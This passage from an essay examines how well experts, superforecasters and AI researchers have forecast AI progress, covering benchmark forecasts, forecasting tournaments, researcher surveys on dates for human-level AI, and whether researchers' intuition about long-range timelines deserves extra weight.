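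The size of the miss on MATH depended on when Google published Minerva, the model that raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%. Google published it on the day the question closed. If Google had published it a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too high, even though the forecasters would still have misunderstood how fast the field was moving.

Participants may not have tried hard, since the average participant stood to win only about $80 per benchmark. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a team with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score. The 2022 result was already near the 75th percentile of that forecast.

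In July 2022, Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts of the best MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, which means he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The best MMLU score was 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better.

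This was a great improvement, but two results are too few to establish that he was well calibrated. A forecaster whose ranges are far too wide will also find that most results land near the middle. Steinhardt acknowledges the small sample. He also had only loose expectations in the first year, but wrote down a full probability distribution in the second. He thinks researchers generally do better in formal forecasts with some incentive to be right than in hallway chats. So he may have improved by working harder on the forecast as well as by learning from the first year.

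His written reasoning shows how a researcher can use technical knowledge in a forecast. For MATH, he listed possible sources of improvement and estimated how many percentage points each could add. He found it easy to imagine a total of 14 points, and the actual gain was about 18. Afterwards he guessed where they had come from:

- 9 points from a larger, better-trained model (GPT-4)
- 2 points from training on more data
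- 8 points from training the model to set out solutions step by step
- minus 1 point because it had seen less mathematical text in fine-tuning

He had doubted that anyone would use a larger or better-trained model for this, and had expected the two improvements together to add only about 6 points. He had forgotten that new models would also train on more data. He had also hoped that a better way of choosing among a model's answers would add about 8 points. Researchers did find one, but it broke the contest's rules on training data, so it added nothing to the official score. His total was close partly because these errors cancelled out.

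Hypermind's forecasters could learn from the same bad year and read Steinhardt's new forecasts before their own closed in August. They did reasonably well on MATH but badly underestimated MMLU again. At one point their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had noted that combining two existing methods should already give about 74%. Hypermind's interface may have contributed to the error, since one participant recalled that an earlier version had prevented people from entering wide ranges. Still, the contrast suggests that feedback helps more when a forecaster knows enough to work out what went wrong, because someone who learns only that the last forecast was too low must guess how far to raise the next one.

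### Experts and superforecasters on the same questions

The largest comparison between experts and other forecasters is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute recruited 169 experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments, usually on geopolitics. Accounts differ on the size of each group, but according to one of the institute's posts, there were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

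The experts specialised in various risks, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's summary of the results compares superforecasters with experts answering questions in their own field, but gives no separate score for people who train models. The experts were also an unusual group. According to comments on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

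By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been settled. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
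| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress, but the superforecasters were further off every time. On the yes-or-no Olympiad question, the experts gave an 8.6% chance, for a Brier score of (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%, for a score of (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95. Both scores are terrible, since answering 50% would have scored 0.25. But a single surprise does not prove that either group was badly calibrated, because events given an 8.6% chance should happen about one time in twelve.

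The experts forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters did, but it is unclear by how much. All four surprises went the same way, and if the outcomes were independent, the experts' probabilities would make the whole set about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' probabilities would. But the outcomes were not independent, because better language models raised all four results. If that one cause had decided everything, the ratio would be closer to the 4 to 1 of the Olympiad question alone.

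Part of the experts' advantage was probably that they knew about recent results. Steinhardt notes that Minerva had just scored 50% on MATH when the superforecasters, in the tournament's first stage, put only a 5% chance on a score above 55% in 2024. The experts gave much higher forecasts, perhaps because they knew about Minerva. One participant wrote that they had learned GPT-4's MMLU result months before the public and so left that question to others. Early access to results is useful to anyone who wants a forecast, but it is different from intuition about how the field develops.

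The experts may also have expected rapid progress for reasons that had little to do with AI. Expecting rapid progress made experts on climate technology less accurate than the superforecasters. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. If specialists in any technology tend to expect it to advance quickly, how insightful they seem will depend on whether it does.

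Across all 38 questions, domain experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. According to the institute, this was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat extending the trend. These figures cover climate, weapons and other subjects as well as AI, so we can't tell from them how well extending the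 trend would have done on the AI questions alone.

Researchers may also learn about AI from training models without learning how wide to make their forecast ranges. For the MATH score in 2024, the AI experts and Steinhardt had almost the same median forecast, 80% and 80.7%. But the experts gave a 5% chance to a score above 95%, while Steinhardt gave the same chance to a score above 97.5%. A year later, the Metaculus crowd put the chance of exceeding the experts' threshold at 15% and Steinhardt's at 7%. Steinhardt attributes the difference to practice with calibration, since people new to forecasting tend to make their ranges too narrow.

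Discussion did not always help the experts. Their forecasts for the cost of the most expensive training run in 2030 started well above the superforecasters' and moved down after the two groups talked, according to a reader who checked the tournament report. Both groups ended at roughly $100 million to $180 million. Cotra and Piper thought this was far too low and predicted that a run would cost more than $1 billion by 2025. The question won't be settled until 2030, but if Cotra and Piper are right that the forecasts were too low, the experts made theirs worse by deferring to the superforecasters.

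### One-year forecasts since 2025

By the end of 2024, people in the field knew that AI progress had been underestimated, so later forecasts test whether forecasters had learned from that mistake. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that 421 people took part, mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience with AI, but 80% of those had at most five years of it. That leaves at most about 60 participants with more than five years of experience, and Epoch AI gives no separate results for them.

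| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
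| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The starting levels for two benchmarks jumped while the survey was open because OpenAI announced strong results for its o3 model. Even so, the median forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were very close to the actual results. The RE-Bench match may be partly luck, since the result covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks and newer models might have scored higher. Participants expected too high a score on SWE-Bench Verified, so they were not simply adding a bit to every guess.

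The forecasters' written reasons help explain the miss on Cybench. Some just said the benchmark seemed hard and did not extend the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking skills, but machine learning experience offers little practice in predicting what companies will do.

In proportion, the median forecast most overestimated public concern about technology, at about three times its actual level, and most underestimated revenue. The survey gave an out-of-date starting figure for revenue, which explains only part of the error. With the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, a participant who expected revenue to triple would have predicted $19.2 billion, but revenue grew about 4.8 times. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on effects in the wider world partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

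Participants also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models are. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of the median forecasts is (0.16 + 0.12 + 0.49) / 3 ≈ 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Most of the error came from participants who doubted that AI could give non-experts meaningful help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

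The survey forecasts that did well on benchmarks were medians of 421 people's answers. Medians are usually more accurate than the individual forecasts behind them, as they were in the 2022 tournament, so the survey is a poor guide to how accurate a single researcher will be. Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, made new predictions for 2026 in mid-January. She writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March her forecast of the time horizon on software tasks already looked clearly too conservative.

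The Forecasting Research Institute has run a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. Its experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people in AI policy. The institute compared these groups' forecasts on questions where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. So computer scientists' forecasts hardly differ from economists', even if computer scientists know more about the future of AI. In METR's trial of software developers, machine learning and economics experts also made almost identical predictions, which were equally wrong.

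LEAP's forecasts, like the earlier ones, have mostly been too low. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of only 15. Earlier models had solved three of the problems between them, though no single model had solved more than one. The forecast was certainly too low for the question asked, but a score on so few problems is an unreliable measure of how much AI had improved.

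In spring 2026, LEAP asked how long METR's time horizon would be at the end of the year, at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

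If this figure has since doubled every 3.6 months, the pace reported in November for METR's time horizon, it would now be about 12 hours, more than three times the forecasts. This estimate is rough because METR has changed its tasks in the meantime. At the same pace, AI would have reached eight-hour tasks around October 2026. The median expert expected that in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2028. The superforecasters were therefore slightly closer on this question, although they had done worse than the experts on AI in 2022.

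LEAP's forecast about mathematics is harder to judge. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous open questions. A quarter of the experts said 81% or more, and another quarter said 30% or less. The list includes the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it that he had found with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The next day the community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the proof as correct, according to its *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

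If this proof counts as a yes, the median forecast did well by the usual measure, with a Brier score of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. But the score doesn't reflect that the proof appeared 14 years before the deadline. If the experts thought the chance was the same every year, 60% by 2040 implies only about 8% by November 2026. Many probably thought the yearly chance would rise over time, which makes the implied figure even lower. A forecast with a distant deadline can therefore score well even if the forecaster badly misjudged the speed of progress.

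### From one year to ten

Most of these errors are underestimates. Forecasters underestimated AI on tests of language, mathematics and programming, but they overestimated robots, game-playing AI and image classifiers facing altered pictures. The experts in METR's trial also overestimated how much AI would speed up software developers. The record suggests that since about 2021, people have tended to underestimate AI on problems whose answers are easy to check, but not on every kind of task.

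Even this narrow lesson rests on few independent cases. Improvements in language models explain the missed forecasts on MATH, on MMLU, in the 2022 survey and at the Olympiad, and the teams that measured those misses were often measuring the same event. The lesson could also stop being true, as it did for SWE-Bench Verified in 2025.

So far, forecasters' accuracy about the near future has not helped identify who is right about the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of the risks facing humanity by 2100. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

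Short-term skill may still matter for long-term forecasts despite the correlation of zero. With 38 questions, luck has a large effect on each person's score, which could hide a moderate link. People who disagree about the long term may also agree about the short term. A comment on the institute's announcement quotes the tournament report as finding surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least worried about AI. If two people make the same forecasts for 2025, the events of that year cannot show which of them is right about 2100. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither experts nor superforecasters changed the other group's views much in four months of discussion.

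Forecasters who succeed at short-term questions may even learn habits that hurt their longer forecasts. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, observes that expecting slow change is a good rule over a few months but may be a bad one over decades. Forecasters might pick up such a rule without knowing where it came from and keep using it where it fails.

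Sempere gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. Suppose one forecaster says 2% every January and another says 0%. After 49 years without a catastrophe, the one who said 0% has the better record. If the catastrophe comes in the fiftieth year, the sum of squared errors is 49 × 0.0004 + 0.9604 = 0.98 for the first forecaster and 1 for the second, so the better forecaster takes half a century to move slightly ahead. This is also a reason not to be too impressed by the algorithm that predicted no change in the 2022 tournament, since many of its successes were on rare events that did not happen.

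A growth forecast that looks nearly right after one year can also be far off after five, because errors in the growth rate compound. Many participants in AI Digest's survey expected revenue to grow two- to threefold in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. A forecast of threefold growth was therefore too low by a factor of 1.6. If both rates continued for five years, the forecast would be too low by a factor of 1.6⁵ ≈ 10. Revenue is unlikely to grow that fast for so long, but the same arithmetic applies to forecasts of time horizons and computing power.

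The tournament's next group of questions will be scored in 2030. The institute can then check whether the people who were most accurate after two or three years were also the most accurate after eight.

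## Researchers' dates for human-level AI

We can't yet score a forecast that human-level AI will arrive in 2047 for accuracy, but we can check researchers' forecasts in other ways. Researchers who can predict the date should give about the same answer when the question is worded differently. They should roughly agree with each other, since they have learned from the same field, and they should change their dates when, and only when, there is important news. We can also check some older predictions whose dates have passed. Failing these checks is more informative than passing them, because two very different answers to the same question can't both be right, while researchers could be consistent and unanimous and still be wrong.

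### Ten features of the task

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, first asked whether predicting when AI will match human cognitive ability is a task experts could be good at. They judged it against ten task features drawn from the work of Shanteau and of Kahneman and Klein, and gave an overall verdict without grading each feature. The table shows how each feature applies in 2026.

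| Experts do better when | Dating human-level AI |
|---|---|
| The subject matter stays the same | Methods change every few years |
| They judge things, not behaviour | Unclear, since the date depends on the technology and on what companies and governments do |
| They agree about what they are looking at | They disagree about which results matter and what counts as human-level |
| The problem is fairly predictable | Broad trends exist, but nobody knows what score on them amounts to human-level AI |
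| Everyone expects some errors | Nobody expects the exact year |
| The task repeats | The event happens once |
| They get feedback | None until the AI arrives or the predicted date passes |
| They can analyse the problem objectively | Partly, by fitting curves |
| They can split the problem into parts | Yes, though many forecasters don't |
| Decision aids are common | More common than in 2012 |

Armstrong and Sotala found only one feature of the task clearly favourable, its tolerance of errors, and expected the predictions to be very poor. They considered the lack of feedback especially damaging. The task has since become somewhat easier, because forecasters can now extrapolate from measures such as METR's time horizon. Forecasters can also make it easier themselves by building a model, fitting it to data and testing it with interim predictions. Armstrong and Sotala noted that surprisingly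 many published predictions did none of this, and that some rested only on the author's feeling.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", meaning hard work and money, from "insight", meaning new and unexpected ideas. People can estimate how long grind will take fairly well. For instance, the release dates that companies announce for video games are often too early but rarely absurd. It is much harder to predict when an insight will come. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, since mathematicians seldom tried to predict when it would be solved. The insights behind human-level AI may be even harder to predict, because the hypothesis was clearly stated and mathematicians knew what they had to prove, whereas nobody knew which ideas AI would need.

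A forecast that AI will reach human level once computers are powerful enough assumes that the whole problem is grind, work that takes effort but no new insight. Armstrong and Sotala accept such a forecast only if the forecaster shows that no new insight is needed, which forecasters often fail to do. But progress that depends on many insights can also be predictable. The number of transistors on a chip grew steadily, a trend known as Moore's law, because the effects of a great many engineers' ideas averaged out.

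### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

Armstrong and Sotala then examined a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint if the author gave a range. The years varied enormously, and two experts often differed by fifty years.

The data did not support the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of 55 predictions where Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of it. The data fit better with the theory that people always predict AI is about twenty years away. Among the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) named a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern.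 Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from past failed ones.

The comparison with non-experts rested on an error, as Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public dataset had no column showing who was an expert. It did have a column showing how each person had reached their prediction, and exactly 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority". That label seems to have covered both experts who relied on their own intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. Experts who gave an argument or a model were therefore counted as non-experts.

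Five people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was among the "experts", and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter was among the "non-experts". Even with correct labels, 95 predictions would have been too few to show that the groups were the same. The 95% interval for the gap between 34% and 39% runs from about 15 points in one direction to 26 in the other.

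Grace did not redo the full comparison, but Armstrong supplied a breakdown of the data by profession.

| Group | Dates 10 to 25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look different, but the percentages suggest they contained 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, so a single prediction can shift a figure by several points. The pattern is also hard to explain by experience. Researchers working on general AI resembled futurists more than they resembled other AI researchers, perhaps because people who expect general AI soon are more likely to make it their career.

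The correction doesn't affect the argument from task features, which didn't depend on the spreadsheet. Predictors still disagree widely, and Armstrong still saw a preference for dates about twenty years away in every group except "everyone else".

The resemblance to failed predictions is weaker evidence than it seems. The 15 failures include only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012, so they leave out old predictions with distant dates. Every prediction that had come due was bound to be a failure, because nobody had built human-level AI. The failures do show that confident people, most of them writing before the slump in AI funding and interest in the 1980s and 1990s, gave dates that were far too early, but not that later forecasters did the same. Someone who wrote in 2012 that AI was 16 to 25 years away may still be right, since that means 2028 to 2037. But a correct date wouldn't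 by itself show skill, because someone who predicts AI in twenty years, and repeats this every year, will eventually be right.

### Two questions about nearly the same event

The AI Impacts surveys offer a much larger test of consistency. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe two ways in which they asked researchers about human-level AI:

- High-level machine intelligence exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
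- Full automation of labor exists when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

For both questions, respondents were told to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt, and to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

In all three surveys, researchers expected full automation to become feasible much later than high-level machine intelligence. But if occupations consist of tasks, machines that do every task better can also do every occupation better, so full automation should become feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence. The table gives the year by which the researchers' combined forecast reached 50%.

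| Survey | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Each respondent got one of the two questions at random, according to the LessWrong post *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*. Nobody answered both, so we can't accuse any single researcher of contradiction. But random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, and in 2023 the groups were large, with 1,714 and 774 members, so the difference between their answers must come almost entirely from the questions.

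Whether researchers answered in years or in probabilities also affected their forecasts, as it had for the top-forty song in 2016. In 2023, some researchers named the years by which high-level machine intelligence would have a given chance of arriving, and their forecasts reached 50% after 17 years. Others gave the chance of it arriving within three fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and their forecasts reached 50% after 34 years.

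Grace and colleagues also estimated a date from researchers' own experience. Each respondent said how much of the distance to human-level performance their area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If an area had covered a third of the distance in ten years, the rest would take another twenty at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years. This is hard to reconcile with the 24 years that respondents gave for high-level machine intelligence, which requires human-level performance at every task. Half of the projections for single areas are longer than 19 years, so the slowest area should take much longer than that. By this comparison the 24-year answer looks too short, although the 93 years for full automation looks too long compared with that answer.

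### What the gap says about intuition

Simon describes intuition as recognising cues in a situation. Both groups of respondents faced the same situation, the state of AI in October 2023. If they could recognise from it how much time remained, the wording of the question should have made little difference, just as an experienced nurse's view of a sick infant shouldn't depend on whether a colleague asks about symptoms or diagnosis. The two 50% dates are 69 years apart, so at least one must be off by 35 years or more, whatever the right answer is.

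Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, and some possible causes don't involve poor judgment by the respondents. Respondents may have read "task" narrowly, as something like translating a page or folding a shirt, although Grace meant it to cover whole occupations as well. Doing a job also requires combining many such tasks and deciding which to do next, so under the narrow reading, machines could master every task long before every job.

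The questions also came in different contexts. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably name a later date, and may be right to. If so, the later date is more carefully considered than the popular forecast of 2047. Also, only the question about high-level machine intelligence told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

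Some of the gap may come from the statistics. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. If a respondent gives full automation a 5% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 30% within 50, the year their curve reaches 50% depends on the shape of curve the analyst chose. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends against quoting only the median year. For a simple summary, it suggests saying that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103.

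Respondents also spent about a quarter of an hour on the whole survey, so it is a reasonable test of their quick intuition but not of what they could work out with a day to think. Grace, who led the surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that there is little reason to consider the forecasts highly reliable and that people should treat them as rough estimates. She still values them, partly because policymakers have to guess about the future anyway, and many informed guesses are often better than one person's unstated guess.

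These explanations may mean that researchers' answers were consistent, but they don't make their dates reliable. If "every task" and "every job" meant different things to respondents, we don't know which answer, if either, was their date for human-level AI.

### How far the dates move

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, researchers' predicted date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, and their date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. The survey had expanded from two publication venues to six, but researchers from the new venues held similar opinions, so the shift probably reflects a real change in opinion. Forecasters should respond to releases like ChatGPT and GPT-4, which came out between the two surveys.

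The expected wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 37 years to 24, and the wait for full automation fell from 142 years to 93. Although the second drop is much larger in years, both are reductions of about 35%, roughly what we would expect if researchers had decided that AI was progressing one and a half times as fast as they had thought. They may have judged the news sensibly even though the dates they were adjusting were unreliable.

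The forecasts changed less consistently between 2016 and 2022. The date for high-level machine intelligence moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation moved 28 years later. The same six years of research can't easily justify both shifts, though sampling error may explain part of the discrepancy, since the 2016 survey was the smallest. AI Impacts has since published results from a 2024 edition as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

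Comparing surveys is risky because different people answer each time. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem by surveying the same people twice. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 members of its LEAP panel rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The institute reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are modest, but individual ratings moved more. Over nine months in which everyone could see the same advances in AI, 15% of participants raised their rating by more than a level and 11% lowered theirs by more than a level. Some of them must have had private reasons to change their minds, but part of the movement is probably random variation of the kind found in doctors'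 repeated estimates.

Opinion about dates has swung since then. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* describes how the podcast host Rob Wiblin recorded a video on why many experts expected human-level AI later than they had a year before. By the time he published it, opinion was already moving back towards earlier dates. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a common name for human-level AI.)

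In November 2026 many forecasters moved their dates earlier again after METR's report on the pace of research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but thinks they should have made much of it months before, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace. He has a point, because a forecaster who can guess which way a coming report will change their dates should change them before it arrives. Large jumps after an unsurprising report suggest that forecasters had ignored available evidence.

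Mowshowitz also warns that people who compare these dates often mean different events. One forecaster may mean AI that can take over AI research, another may mean AI that can do all white-collar work, and a third may mean the point after which people can no longer change the outcome. Two forecasters can therefore give dates for "AGI" that are years apart even when they expect the same things to happen.

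### Where experts agree

LEAP's 2026 question was much more exact than most. It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel's members will agree that AGI exists. It then asked in which year this will happen, if it does. To qualify, an AI system must meet all of these conditions:

- It is commercially available.
- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.
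- It does so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of human-level AI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

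Leaving out the assumption that human-level AI will eventually arrive makes 2050 sound more likely than the experts think it is. If there is an 80% chance that it ever arrives, and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 given that it ever does, the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the chance under the assumption must reach 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the experts' figures of 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, which gives a date of about 2057.

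The 2026 question also depends on what panel members will agree on. It asks for the probability of their agreement, so someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues will argue about it for ten years should answer 2050. An earlier LEAP question had a related problem. It asked what share of panelists would later say that AI had progressed rapidly, but the institute's report presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected this after a reader objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

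LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and requires only 90% of tasks, so it should be easier to meet than high-level machine intelligence. Yet LEAP's experts gave a slightly later date than researchers did in 2023, even though they answered after two and a half more years of rapid progress. The later date may be partly due to the many economists and policy specialists on the panel, and the wording may explain the rest.

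Experts' and superforecasters' dates differ by only three years, a small gap for events decades away. This agreement is reassuring only if the two groups reached their dates independently. If the same forecasts influenced both groups, they are little help in checking each other, like the A/B testers who shared the same beliefs about web pages.

People who build or study AI agree less with one another. In all three AI Impacts surveys, researchers who did their undergraduate degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those who did theirs in North America. Experience of training models seems unlikely to explain that difference.

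Researchers' predictions also seem to vary with where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviewees mostly agreed that AI agents would get better at coding, then mathematics, and eventually at developing AI themselves. Their predictions diverged after that point, which suggests that agreement ends roughly where researchers' experience does. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies. Company researchers may know more, since they see models before the public does, but they may also have joined those companies because they already expected rapid progress. The interviews can't distinguish between these explanations.

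### "It just feels like a decade to me"

Few researchers explain how experience leads them to a particular date. Andrej Karpathy, whose tuning experiments with an AI agent came up earlier, did so in October 2025. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why the industry should expect a "decade of agents" rather than a year. Karpathy had in mind an agent that could do the work of an employee or intern. He said agents weren't intelligent enough, were poor at using a computer and couldn't remember what people had told them before.

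Patel replied that he saw these gaps too but didn't know how to turn them into a date, and asked why Karpathy expected ten years rather than one or fifty. Karpathy said he based the estimate on his own intuition and on extrapolating from about 15 years in the field. He called the problems "tractable" and "surmountable" but still difficult, and said "if I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me".

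This could well be attribute substitution, with a judgment of difficulty standing in for an estimate of time. Karpathy is highly qualified to judge how difficult a problem in AI is, but how long it will take also depends on how many people work on it, how much computing power they have, how much AI speeds up their research, and whether something else has to come first. "Difficult but surmountable" rules out next month and never, but it fits four or twenty-five years as naturally as ten.

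In one of Karpathy's own projects, the difficulty of the problem was a poor guide to how long it would take. In OpenAI's early years he worked on agents that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He now thinks the project, which seemed sensible at the time, was far too early. The agents learned by trial and error, and they succeeded too rarely to learn much. Researchers first had to build large language models, which nobody on the project could have scheduled.

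His sense of how hard the remaining problems were also changed quickly. In October he said that agents could not yet replace an employee because "they just don't work". By December he was handing about 80% of his coding to agents, and he told a podcast in March that he had hardly typed a line of code since (Fortune, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*, he concluded that agents had crossed a "threshold of coherence" that December. This doesn't refute his forecast, because writing code under an expert's direction is only part of an employee's job and ten years have not passed. But a date based on how hard the remaining problems feel can't be very reliable if that feeling can change so much in two months.

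On a more charitable reading, difficulty is only part of Karpathy's reasoning. He would also be starting from what the industry promises and moving the date back because similar promises have been premature. He mentioned 15 years of watching people make predictions and seeing how they turned out, and recalled that researchers had several times tried to build complete agents too early, first with games and then with his own project. Adjusting the date this way is sound, much like lowering the first guess about Julie's grades. He was also open about relying on intuition.

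Karpathy might also have been counting breakthroughs. He said that he had lived through two or three "seismic shifts" in AI, and that they arrive with almost surprising regularity. Three in 15 years is one every five years, so if human-level agents need two more, a decade is about right. But three events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If such shifts come at random, three in 15 years is compatible with an average gap of 1.7 to 24 years, so two more would take between 3 and 48 years on average. The range would be narrower if the shifts were more regular, but Karpathy would still have to know how many remain.

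Correcting for premature promises has a similar weakness, because the correction depends on which promises the researcher remembers. Promises about game-playing agents were premature, but forecasts of AI's scores in mathematics and programming have mostly been too low since about 2021. A researcher who had learned from those forecasts would choose an earlier date.

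## Whether researchers' long-range judgment deserves extra weight

A sceptic can turn the psychology of intuition into a short argument against trusting researchers' dates for human-level AI:

1. Intuition becomes skilled only where cues reliably predict outcomes and the person has practised with good feedback.
2. Training models provides both for many local judgments, such as whether a run is about to fail.
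3. It does not provide both for long-range judgments, such as when AI will match people at most work.
4. So a researcher's sense of the date is not skilled recognition.

The conclusion would follow even if researchers had no skill at local judgments, though that skill may make them overconfident about distant dates.

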